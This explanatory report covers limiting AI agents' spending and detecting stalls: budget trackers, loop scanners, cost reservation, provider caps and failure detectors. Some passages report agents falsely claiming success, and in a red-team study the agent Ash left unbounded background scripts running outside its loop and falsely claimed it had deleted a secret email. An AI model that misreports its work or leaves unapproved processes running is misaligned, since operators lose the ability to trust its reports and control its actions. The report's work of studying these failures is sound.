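The simplest way to help a model manage its effort is to tell it how much of its budget is left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that adds a short note at every step with the used and remaining budget for each tool. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a similar countdown in tokens, which only the model sees. This budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it to finish an action.

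The countdown also differs from the bill because it counts each token only once. In the earlier example of a 400-step run, it would have counted about 800,000 tokens instead of 161.6 million. Anthropic warns that if the budget is too small, the model may refuse the task, narrow it, or stop early with a partial result. It recommends starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of what similar tasks have used.

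Developers can also train a model to respect a limit. The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) sets a token budget and requires the agent to state, before each step, how many tokens the step will use. Only the agent's own output counts towards the budget, so the budget limits how much the agent writes but not how much it re-reads. The earlier experiments with length penalties showed that how much accuracy drops depends on how strong the penalty is and how good the rest of the training is.

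**Forcing an end or a continuation.** Software around the model can cut the reasoning off and ask for an answer. A well-timed cut could save up to half of the reasoning tokens, but the software has to recognise the right moment as it happens. A simple length limit can cut off the answer too. OpenAI warns that a call may reach its output limit before producing any visible text, and that the customer still pays for the reasoning. It suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first.

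The software can also prolong reasoning by removing the end marker when the model tries to stop and adding a word such as "Wait". The model may then correct a mistake, but it may also abandon a right answer, as in the failing attempts that *ARBOR* examined.

**Effort settings.** The large providers let customers choose how hard a model should try, but none of these settings is a limit.

| Provider | Levels | What the setting does |
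|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Five, from low to max | A "behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" that affects reasoning, text and tool calls |
| OpenAI | Up to seven, from none to max, depending on the model | Guides how much the model thinks; the model still adapts to the task |
| Google, for Gemini 3 | Up to four, from minimal to high | Gives relative guidelines without guaranteeing a number of tokens |

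Google also had an earlier setting for the number of thinking tokens, but the model could go over or under that number. Anthropic's *Effort* recommends starting at the high setting for Claude Fable 5.2 and says that max often brings only a small gain. At the low setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, in long agent tasks. Turning effort down to save money can therefore leave more work unfinished.

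Raising the effort setting doesn't reliably help either. *CaveBench* (2026) compared low and high effort on 200 questions that required physical reasoning from images. OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, but Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. On 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its extra-high setting cost nearly a hundred times as much per puzzle and increased the number solved from two to nine (2.4% to 10.6%). The models were failing to pick out the right details in the image, and more reasoning couldn't supply them. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that extra-high effort still clearly improved results on contest maths, but helped very little on a test that relied more on recall.

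*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. Chance alone would produce some of these reversals. If an agent solves every task 80% of the time at either setting, it will solve 16% of them at low effort and fail them at high effort. An operator should therefore compare settings over repeated runs of their own tasks.

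### Whether better models will make limits unnecessary

The best argument for relying on the models is that several of these failures shrink as models improve. Larger models loop less, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always reported reaching its goal, while a weaker model often didn't. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot, GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, compared with 26.8% and 34.2% for the other two models. Outside limits also do damage, as when the cutoff left Opus 5 with nothing to show for a run that could have scored above 0.9. On this view, the operator should tell a good model what the task is worth and let it decide when to stop.

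Models' self-control doesn't improve as reliably as their skill. Smyth and colleagues found that more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Opus 5 had the highest average score in the *Agent in a Bottle* experiment but still used up one budget without delivering its answers. People also give better models harder tasks, and Pipis and colleagues found that harder problems produced more loops. Anthropic itself sells an enforced spending cap for its hosted agents, and Avilla (2026) explains why in *Budgets*: "An unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost."

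Better models are a good reason to loosen a limit but not to remove it. Suppose they cut the company's runaways from ten a day to one, and a false stop costs $100. The best of the caps considered earlier would then be 10 million tokens instead of 5 million. Without a cap, the remaining runaway could keep using tokens until somebody noticed it.

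## Setting a limit the agent cannot exceed

An effective limit covers the whole loop and does not depend on the model deciding to stop. Many agent programs have limits that cover only part of a loop or take effect after the agent has spent the money. An operator can check the code for missing limits before the agent spends anything.

### Checking the code for loops

Hou and colleagues built IAL-SCAN, a program that searches agents' source code for loops without an effective bound. It covers agents built with eight popular frameworks (libraries of ready-made agent parts). These frameworks generally offer a limit on steps or turns, but developers can leave it out, switch it off or attach it to the wrong part of the program.

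The loops are easy to overlook because the code may not contain anything that looks like one. A developer may register a tool in one file and connect two stages of a workflow in another, and the framework does the repeating. IAL-SCAN therefore works in stages:

1. It translates each project into a common description that records model calls, tool calls, additions to the stored history, exits and limits.
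2. It draws a graph of which of these can lead to which, and picks out every path that can return to its own start.
3. It keeps the repeating paths that reach something costly, such as a model call, or that make the stored history grow.
4. It discards the paths that an effective limit covers.
5. A language model filters the remaining candidates, and people review the rest.

It can be hard to tell whether a limit covers a path. Suppose a program asks an agent for a draft, has a second model score it, and repeats until the score is high enough. A limit of ten turns on the agent applies to each draft separately. If the score never gets high enough, the agent keeps writing drafts without exceeding its limit.

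One loop that IAL-SCAN found is in the code that bisheng, an open-source project, uses to call models from the company Moonshot. The code sends the message history to the model and reads a field in the reply that gives the reason the model stopped writing. If the model stopped to request a tool, the loop continues. When the tool is a web search, the code adds the request and a matching tool message to the history, then sends the longer history back to the model, so each round costs more than the last. An inner exit ends the handling of the current tool requests but not the outer loop. The outer loop has no counter or time limit, so it ends only when the model stops requesting searches.

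Hou and colleagues ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 open-source agent projects, which produced 340 candidates. The language model cut these to 74, and the human reviewers confirmed 68 of those, across 47 projects.

| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error, with no limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls, with no limit | 16 |
| Agents talking to each other, with no limit on turns | 14 |
| A workflow that loops back without an effective limit | 9 |
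| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

All 68 cases lacked a strong bound, and many had other, overlapping causes. In 28, a tool's result controlled the retries, and in 26 the model's output determined when to stop. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, a reasonable repair can become a loop. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again. That works for a single faulty reply, but the code keeps retrying for as long as the model returns nothing.

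The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned. IAL-SCAN finds code that could loop forever, but in practice the model may always stop after a few steps, so 0.7% is not a failure rate. IAL-SCAN also missed seven unbounded loops that the researchers found by checking alerts from two other methods. In repeated runs, it recovered 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases because the language model filtered differently each time. It reads only Python, and it can't detect a loop that has a limit but makes no progress. For example, an agent that changes a line of code back and forth 200 times would pass the audit if it had a limit of 200 steps.

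An operator could ask a general coding agent to do the same audit. In a comparison on 264 of the projects, OpenAI's Codex found 50 of the 68 cases but used 34 times as many tokens as IAL-SCAN, and it ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects. Its extra alerts did help identify the seven cases that IAL-SCAN had missed. For an agent that will run unattended, using both methods is probably worth the extra tokens.

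### What overspending looks like

Khan approached the problem from the other end, by collecting complaints from people whose agents had overspent. The catalogue has 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026, all taken from public bug reports about 21 agent projects. Another 47 entries support them without describing an incident: 28 in which a project's developers acknowledged a gap, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism:

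| Mechanism | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that the user can't see properly | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget control in the software | 12 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 |
| Provider settings that the software silently drops | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate the cost | 6 |

These counts are rough. A second person classified the entries independently, and Khan measured the agreement between the two classifications with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.837 for the type of report, such as a fixed bug or a feature request, but only 0.44 for the mechanism. Some entries fit two mechanisms, as when the software ignores a setting that was supposed to limit retries. The 0.837 doesn't measure agreement on the division into 63 incidents and 47 supporting entries,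 which used different categories.

The catalogue also cannot be used to estimate how often agents overspend, because Khan searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". As a partial check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects chosen without those terms and found similar reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified the reports.

One user reported losing about $2,150, most of the catalogue's total losses, and another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code. In one framework, the component that monitored the agent sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call, which a limit on the number of calls would have done little to prevent. Developers often fixed such bugs within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case in which the fix came before a user had paid.

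Many articles about agents repeat a story of a much larger loss. In the usual version, four agents were researching market data when two of them began asking each other for clarification and continued for 11 days, at a cost of $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company whose account also promoted its product for preventing such failures. The weekly costs in the story are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to only $25,658. Servers and other services might explain the difference, but Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* describes the whole $47,000 as spending on model calls.

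PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* considers the figure genuine but reports finding no named victim or conventional post-mortem. PolicyLayer sells protection against such loops. The mechanism is believable, since 14 of the loops that IAL-SCAN found were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. But the amount is too poorly documented to help estimate what a runaway might cost.

### Reserving money before spending it

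A simple budget check adds up the cost of each call after it returns and stops the run once the total reaches the limit. Anhaia offers a short program of this kind, with a limit of $1 per conversation, as a remedy for the $47,000 loop. If a conversation has cost 95 cents and the next call costs 20 cents, the program stops the conversation at $1.15, which is 15 cents over the limit. The program also checks the budget before it checks whether the reply was the final answer, so if the 20-cent call finished the job, it reports an error and discards the answer.

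Reservation avoids this by setting aside the largest possible cost of a call before making it:

1. **Quote.** Work out the most the call could cost, from the length of the input, the maximum length of the output and any tool fees.
2. **Reserve.** If the quote fits within the money that is neither spent nor reserved, reserve it. Otherwise refuse the call.
3. **Call.** Send the request with the same maximum output length as in the quote.
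4. **Settle.** Record what the call actually cost.
5. **Release.** Return the rest of the reservation to the budget.

Suppose a run has a $2 budget and has spent 50 cents. Its next call sends 200,000 tokens to Claude Opus 5.5 and may write up to 20,000. If the cached history has expired, storing it again costs $1, and a full-length reply costs 40 cents, so the call could cost $1.40. The run has $1.50 left, so the program reserves $1.40 and lets the call go ahead. The cache is still intact, so reading the history costs 4 cents, and the model writes 2,000 tokens for another 4 cents. The program records 8 cents as spent and releases the remaining $1.32.

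At every moment,

spent + reserved ≤ cap.

Reserving can't break this rule, because the program refuses any quote that would. Settling can't either, because a call costs no more than its quote. Khan proves a version of this, assuming that the quote doesn't underestimate the input and that the provider respects the output limit, keeps its prices fixed during the run and reports usage truthfully.

The provider may have charged for a failed call, so Khan's program treats the call's whole reservation as spent. Crashes can cause a different problem when several agents share a budget. If a program crashes after reserving $1.40 and before settling, that money stays reserved although nothing is using it. Enough crashes would freeze the whole budget and stall every agent, even if none had overspent. Reservations can expire after a set time to prevent this, but that time has to be longer than the slowest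 call. Otherwise, another agent could spend money that a running call still needs.

### When two sub-agents spend the same money

Checking the balance before each call is not enough when several sub-agents share a budget. Suppose sub-agents A and B share $10 and each wants to make a call that costs $8:

| Time | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees $10 left | | $10 |
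| 2 | | Sees $10 left | $10 |
| 3 | Makes its call | Makes its call | $10 |
| 4 | Records $8 | | $2 |
| 5 | | Records $8 | −$6 |

Both sub-agents checked the balance correctly, and together they spent $16. Ten sub-agents could spend $80 the same way. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order of events.

Reservation prevents the race only if checking the balance and reserving the money happen in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Programs usually do this with a lock, which makes B wait while A checks and reserves. Only $2 is left when B's turn comes, so the program refuses B's call.

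Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents calling Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call had a quoted price of 0.031 cents but cost 0.023 cents.

| Method | Budget (thousandths of a cent) | Calls made | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget, with lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
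| Budget split equally | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan set the model's temperature to zero, so the 30 runs in each row were nearly identical. They show how the race works but not how often it occurs in practice. In a separate test of the cap, with 160 runs at several temperatures, Khan's program never overspent.

The table also shows how a safe method can stop useful work. Splitting 60 equally gave each sub-agent 20, less than the quote of 31, so none of them did anything. With the lock, only one call went ahead, although two would have used only 46 of the 60. The program refused the other sub-agents at once instead of making them wait. After the first call settled, 37 was left, enough for a second quote of 31, so a queue would have allowed one more call after a short delay.

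Khan's program is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject code in which two parts of a program use the same budget. A correct lock protects the budget equally well, but a programmer can forget to add it. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust, so most developers have to rely on locks and test them by starting many sub-agents at once. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked as well as Khan's program.

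### The price of reserving too much

The quote has to cover the worst case, so it is often far above the real cost. In the $2 example, the run has spent 58 cents after the 8-cent call and has $1.42 available. Another 8-cent call leaves $1.34. The program then refuses the next call because its quote is $1.40, even though the call would probably cost 8 cents. The run ends with two thirds of its budget unspent.

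Khan's default method estimates the number of input tokens from the input's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. Across 5,190 calls, it reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. A version that adjusts to earlier calls had a median of 2.1 times. Counting the tokens exactly nearly eliminated over-reservation but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

In a small live test, an agent had 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents. It completed 22 for 4.04 cents, and the program refused the other 18. At that average cost, the budget would have covered about 27 tasks, so the worst-case quotes blocked about five affordable ones.

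Over-reservation matters less with larger budgets. A single agent that makes one call at a time can leave at most slightly less than one quote unspent this way, and a quote of $1.40 is 70% of a $2 budget but only 1.4% of a $100 budget. Sub-agents running in parallel increase the problem because their reservations add up. Fifty simultaneous calls quoted at $1.40 each would reserve $70 but cost about $4. An operator can lower the quotes by shortening the maximum output or trimming the context, or can let calls wait for earlier ones to settle.

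The agent also needs some money left to finish properly. In the *Agent in a Bottle* experiment, the cutoff ended one of Opus 5's runs before the model had submitted any answers. An operator with a $10 budget could stop the agent from starting new work once it has spent $9, and keep the last dollar for saving the results and writing a short report. Many frameworks leave this to the user. When someone asked how the OpenAI Agents SDK could stop more gracefully at its turn limit, a developer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

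### In the agent, at a gateway or at the provider

A limit can sit in three places, and each covers something that the others miss.

| Place | What it covers well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | Steps, retries and the budget of a single task | A bug can disable it, and it usually covers only one process |
| A gateway, meaning a server that passes on every model call | Many agents and several providers at once | It misses spending that doesn't pass through it, such as rented machines |
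| The provider's account | Charges to that account, whichever program caused them | It can be slow, and it may pause useful work along with the runaway |

Khan tested five existing methods on an agent that kept retrying, with a budget of 2 cents. Three were step or turn limits in agent frameworks, one was a cost check inside the program, and one was a gateway called LiteLLM. All five let the agent overspend in all 30 runs, while Khan's reservations never did. Step limits failed because they don't track spending. In a test with a budget of about half a cent, they exceeded it by as much as 1,395%. The cost check and the gateway tracked spending, but only after each call had returned.

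The tiny budgets make the late checks look worse than they usually are, because one extra call is a large share of 2 cents but a trivial share of $50. For a single agent making thousands of small calls, checking afterwards is nearly as good as reserving. Checking afterwards is much less safe when many calls run at once, or when one step can use a large part of the budget, such as the labelling script that ended one of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs.

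A limit inside the agent's program also covers only the spending that goes through that program. A coding agent with a command line may be able to run a script that calls the model directly, and the counter would not record those calls. A gateway can prevent unrecorded calls if it alone holds the key to the provider's account and the agent has no other way to reach the model. The agent then has to go through the gateway even if its own code is faulty.

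PolicyLayer recommends a gateway for this reason, along with a ledger that reserves money before each call. Its sample settings allow 500 tool calls per session, 30 calls per minute and 2 million tokens per day. The daily limit counts an estimate included with each request instead of the tokens the provider billed, so an agent that supplies a low estimate, by mistake or otherwise, can exceed the limit without the gateway detecting it.

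The provider's account is the best place for a final limit, because a limit there still works if every other program has failed. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, a cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month. When spending passes the cap, Google Cloud blocks new requests but lets running ones finish and charges for them. Storage and other persistent resources keep running and costing money.

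With a cap of this kind, one runaway agent can stall other agents. If it uses up the monthly budget on the 10th, every other agent using that service in the project has to stop too, possibly until the 1st of the next month. Google Cloud then lifts the cap automatically, and a faulty agent that is still retrying can start spending again. A person can lift the cap earlier, but it then won't take effect again that month unless someone raises the amount. An operator in a hurry to restart the good agents might leave the whole project without a cap. Giving each important system its own project keeps one system's overspending from stopping another.

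### Limits that act late

A provider's limit depends on how quickly its billing system learns about spending. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced caps for individual projects that use Google's Gemini models. The caps have a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for anything they spend during it. The possible overspending is roughly

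spending per minute × delay in minutes + cost of the calls still running.

A project that spends $20 a minute could exceed its cap by about $200 plus the cost of calls already running. An operator who can't afford to spend more than $1,000 should therefore set the cap below $800. The calculation should use the highest spending rate the system could reach, because a runaway that starts a hundred sub-agents will spend much faster than a normal run. A per-minute spending limit at the gateway would bound that rate and therefore the overspending.

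Google Cloud bases its caps on estimated costs at list prices so that it can react before actual costs appear, which usually takes up to a day but can take longer. The estimates leave out discounts, so a customer who pays half the list price could hit a $1,000 cap after spending $500.

Billing data can also be wrong. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) describes a fault in August 2025 that charged some Gemini users for images they never generated. Developers said usage data took up to 48 hours to appear. One reported that charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes after they deleted all their access keys, and another reported charges of more than $70,000. PPC Land argues that a spending cap would have limited the damage. A cap would probably also have stopped work that cost very little, because it would have counted the false charges. A separate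 record of token use would at least have shown the operator that the agents had not caused the bill.

That record also depends on the provider, because most programs take the cost of a call from the usage report that comes with the reply. Khan simulated reports that were too low. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, exceeding the cap by an average of 138%. Correcting the record against the true bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%.

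Such frequent correction is impossible when billing data arrives a day late, but the operator can still compare the totals every day and, if they differ, reduce the next day's budget. If someone cancels a reply while the model is writing it, the usage report may never arrive, so the program should keep the full reservation until the bill shows the real cost.

### Reasoning that the quote leaves out

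The quote is less reliable for reasoning models because most of what they write may be hidden from the user. Khan reports that hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the limit on output length doesn't cover it. A visible answer of 2,000 tokens could therefore come with 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. At the price of Opus 5.5, that reasoning would cost between $0.20 and $2, and the upper figure exceeds the entire $1.40 quote in the earlier example.

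Khan's claim about the limit seems to be wrong for OpenAI's models, because reasoning alone can use up the output limit before any visible text appears. Other providers and older interfaces may work differently. An operator can test a model by setting a low output limit, asking a hard question and comparing the billed tokens with the limit.

If the limit doesn't cover reasoning, the quote needs a separate allowance for it, based on a reasoning limit the provider enforces rather than on an effort setting. The allowance makes over-reservation worse. In tests with long reasoning, Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

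### The wallet that refilled itself

A prepaid balance can set a firm limit, but only if the account doesn't buy more credit automatically. New paying customers of the Gemini service, for example, start by buying at least $10 of credit, according to Google. Many people turn on automatic purchases so their work won't stop when the credit runs out.

*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio, was using Claude to write code over a weekend, with an account that charged his card $1,000 whenever its balance ran out. He noticed the $1,000 charge when he checked his phone at dinner. Jenkins had set up the refills himself, and he had no spending limit for the agent to get around, although many of his staff had to ask for approval when they reached theirs.

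With automatic refills, the most the account can spend is

starting balance + refill amount × number of refills.

Spending is unlimited unless the number of refills is capped. An account that starts with $1,000 and allows two $1,000 refills a month can spend at most $3,000 that month, as long as the provider cuts off service promptly when the balance reaches zero. Any further refill should need approval from someone who can see what the agent has achieved so far. If nobody is available to approve one on a Saturday night, the agent will sit idle until Monday. Whether that is better than spending another $1,000 depends on what the task is worth.

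## Telling a stalled process from a slow one, and restarting it

Many stalls, unlike those caused by an empty account, leave no record of why the agent is waiting. An operator who sees a silent agent then has to guess whether it has crashed or is only slow, and whether to restart it.

### What theory rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no tool can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. This is called the halting problem. If such a tool existed, someone could write a program that runs the tool on its own code, then loops forever if the tool predicts that it will stop and stops if the tool predicts that it will loop, so the tool would be wrong either way.

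Turing proved that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop, but a tool like IAL-SCAN can still find particular loops. Predicting whether a run will stop also matters less when the run has a limit. A run limited to 200 steps will stop if every step ends, but a step that waits for a reply may never end, so each step needs a time limit too. These limits don't guarantee that the run will finish its task.

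If an agent on another machine doesn't answer, it may have crashed, or its answer may still be on the way. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) assume a system with no shared clock, no limit on how long a message or a step can take, and no way for a process to tell whether another "has died (stopped entirely) or is just running very ...". They prove that if even one process in such a system may stop without warning, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the others will ever agree on a yes-or-no decision.

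Real systems have clocks, and most messages arrive quickly. So an operator can make good guesses about which processes have died, but some guesses will be wrong.

### Guesses that can be withdrawn

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, worked out how much can be done with guesses like these. Their failure detector keeps a list of processes it suspects have crashed, and it can add or remove names at any time. They judge it by completeness, which means that it eventually suspects every process that crashes, and accuracy, which limits how often it suspects healthy ones. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by always suspecting every process or accurate by never suspecting any.

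Processes can reach agreement even when the detector has very little accuracy. If most of them keep working, it is enough that every crashed process eventually stays on some working process's list of suspects, and that at least one working process eventually stays off all the lists. The detector may wrongly suspect the other working processes forever.

Chandra and Toueg outline a simple crash detector. Every process regularly sends the others a message that it is alive. If a message is late, the receiver marks the sender as possibly crashed. If the message then arrives, the receiver removes the mark and allows that sender more time in future. With a limit of 60 seconds, an agent that goes silent for 90 seconds while compiling would cause one false alarm, and the limit might then rise to two minutes. With the longer limit, the detector would also take longer to detect a real crash.

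If such a detector keeps making mistakes, the processes may never reach a decision, but they won't reach conflicting ones. This works because suspicion alone does nothing to the suspected process. Isis, an earlier system, instead forced a wrongly suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. An operator who kills every agent that misses a deadline does the same. This guarantees that an old copy and its replacement never work at the same time, but every false alarm ends a run that hadn't stalled.

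### What each check misses

Most practical checks are variations on a few designs. A heartbeat is a regular signal that a process is alive. A watchdog timer is a countdown outside the process that triggers a restart unless the process keeps resetting it.

| Check | What sets it off | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A step takes too long | A loop made of quick steps |
| Heartbeat | The signal stops | A live agent that is stuck, especially if a separate part of the program sends the signal |
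| Watchdog timer | Nothing resets the countdown | A loop that includes the reset |
| Repetition detector | The agent repeats an action | A loop in which each action is slightly different |
| Check of outside state | The measured result stops improving | Harm or waste that the measure doesn't cover |

The watchdog is much more useful if the agent can't reset it just by being active. For the agent that fixes failing tests, a separate test server could reset the countdown each time another test passes. An agent stuck in a loop of useless edits would then run out of time, even if it stayed busy.

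Heartbeats can also prevent endless retries, the largest group in Khan's catalogue of overspending. *Heartbeat* (Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, 1997) considers networks without timing guarantees, in which processes can crash and connections can lose messages. It proves that without a failure detector, no method can both deliver messages reliably and eventually stop sending them, because a sender that hears nothing never knows when it is safe to give up. Their heartbeat detector solves this without timeouts. The sender can resend a message only when a new heartbeat arrives from the receiver, so the retries end if the receiver has died.

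### How false alarms add up

A timeout that is almost always right for one step can be wrong for a large share of runs. Suppose 1 healthy step in 1,000 takes longer than the timeout allows. If slow steps occur independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy run of 500 steps is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 runs stall and that the timeout flags all of them. It also flags about 386 of the 980 healthy runs, so restarting every flagged run would kill about 19 healthy runs for each stalled one.

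To cut the chance of a false alarm to 1% per run, the operator would need a timeout that only 1 healthy step in 50,000 exceeds. That might mean waiting hours before noticing a real stall. It is usually better to keep the short timeout and follow each alarm with a different check, such as whether the test process is still using the processor. The 980 healthy runs produce about 490 false alarms. If the second check wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of them, the operator loses about five healthy runs instead of 386.

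Different tools also need different timeouts, because reading a file should take seconds but a full set of tests may need an hour. In Zhu and colleagues' records, 4% of tool calls took longer than a minute. A one-minute limit on every call would therefore interrupt at least one call in 87% of 50-call runs, again assuming that calls are independent.

### Detecting repetition and lack of progress

A timeout can't catch an agent that repeats quick steps, so many harnesses also compare its recent actions. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that sends the agent a reminder after five calls in a row to the same tool with identical arguments. Any change in the arguments resets the count. This lets an agent read a long file page by page, but an agent alternating between two failing commands never triggers the reminder.

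*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing each action and its result with all the recent ones, which would catch the alternating commands. However, if the results include the current time, no two will match and the loop will go unnoticed. The comparison may also flag an agent that isn't stuck, such as one that checks on a long compilation and correctly gets "still running" ten times.

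Exact comparison also misses repetition in meaning, such as the same failed idea in new words. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), popular frameworks rely on fixed rules that can't detect this. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, checks for five patterns that suggest an agent is stuck, while LangGraph stops after 25 steps by default. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* proposes converting actions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and raising an alarm when the similarity between consecutive actions exceeds 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. This may flag an agent that is correctly making the same small change to a hundred files.

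A second model can also read the record and judge whether the agent is stuck. The prompt in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) lists signs of being stuck, including error loops and several steps without meaningful progress. But for an agent that isn't stuck, the prompt supplies the summary "Agent completed task successfully". An agent can fail without getting stuck, so an operator who uses this method should have the model judge success separately.

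Measuring the result avoids most of these problems. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests declaring a stall when a measure such as the number of passing tests hasn't improved for a set number of steps. The right number depends on the task, because a large rewrite may make every test fail for hours before they pass again. Records of successful runs can show how long a run normally goes without improvement. After a stall is declared, the *Guide* recommends starting with a mild remedy, a message telling the agent to try a fundamentally different approach. If that fails, the harness can summarise the progress so far and continue with a fresh context.

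### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* found both stalls and endless processes in the same agents. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, an unrestricted command line, an email account and access to Discord. No human approved individual actions, according to the study's online *Research Report* (2026).

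An OpenClaw agent can act without a new request in two ways. OpenClaw prompts it every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and the agent can also schedule tasks for particular times. OpenClaw calls the 30-minute prompt a heartbeat, although it wakes the agent and doesn't prove that the agent is running. In principle, an agent could keep working towards a goal for days by writing its next steps into the checklist.

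The agents rarely kept themselves going. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and Ash did so even when told to act autonomously. Software faults were part of the cause, since scheduled tasks often failed to start. But even after an upgrade on 10 February fixed some of the faults, the researchers didn't see the agents keep going without explicit instructions. A task that never starts can't report its own failure, so a separate program should raise an alarm when an expected result is missing.

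The study's experiment on looping began with a mistake. Ash and Flux seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later emerged that a user had been stepping in every few messages and getting them to write more. To diagnose a loop, an operator therefore needs to know who or what prompted each message, as well as how many there were. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop in four ways:

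| Request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ash should check its files until nothing changes | Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes, checking less and less often, and stopped |
| Ash should write the time of each check into a file and watch that file | Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported "Setup Complete!" |
| Ash and Flux should compare their projects | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the conversation after about six minutes |
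| Ash and Flux should answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question | They continued for at least nine days and designed a system for coordinating agents; Flux also scheduled an endless check for new messages |

The nine-day exchange used few tokens, and it is less surprising than it sounds, because the instructions required each reply to prompt another.

The background scripts are more worrying. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop. It then left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. The scripts ran outside the agent's loop, so a limit on Ash's steps or tokens wouldn't have stopped them, and restarting Ash might have left them running. When a run ends, the harness should list every process still running and stop any the operator hasn't approved.

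Ash's reports were unreliable in other ways, much like the false claims of completion in the benchmark tests. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its email program and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner found the message still in the online mailbox. Another time, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, yet it answered whenever someone new addressed it. It couldn't carry out its decision to stop because it had no way to mute incoming messages.

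The researchers were looking for failures, so the study can't show how common they are. The *Suggestions* page on the study's website collects proposed corrections based on the original logs and labels claims that the logs contradict.

### When starting again is faster

Restarting can help even when nobody knows what went wrong. Suppose a program that makes some random choices finishes in exactly one minute half the time and otherwise never finishes. Without restarts, its average running time is infinite. If the operator restarts it after every minute, the average time T satisfies

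T = 1 + T/2,

because the first minute always passes and half the time the program is back at the beginning. So T is two minutes. For any cutoff c,

average total time = average length of one attempt, cut off at c / probability of finishing within c.

A cutoff that is too long wastes some time, but one that is too short can make success impossible. A cutoff of ten minutes gives 5.5 / 0.5 = 11 minutes. With a cutoff of 50 seconds, the program never finishes, because every attempt ends ten seconds too early.

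Choosing the best cutoff requires knowing how long attempts usually take. As *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) recounts, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that a fixed cutoff is optimal when the distribution of running times is known. For unknown distributions, they gave a sequence of cutoffs that works for all of them:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Most attempts are short, but long ones keep appearing, so every program eventually gets a long enough attempt. The average total time is at most the best possible time multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that best time. With one minute as the unit, the example program would take about 2.2 minutes on average instead of two. Programs that solve logic puzzles and scheduling problems use this kind of restart.

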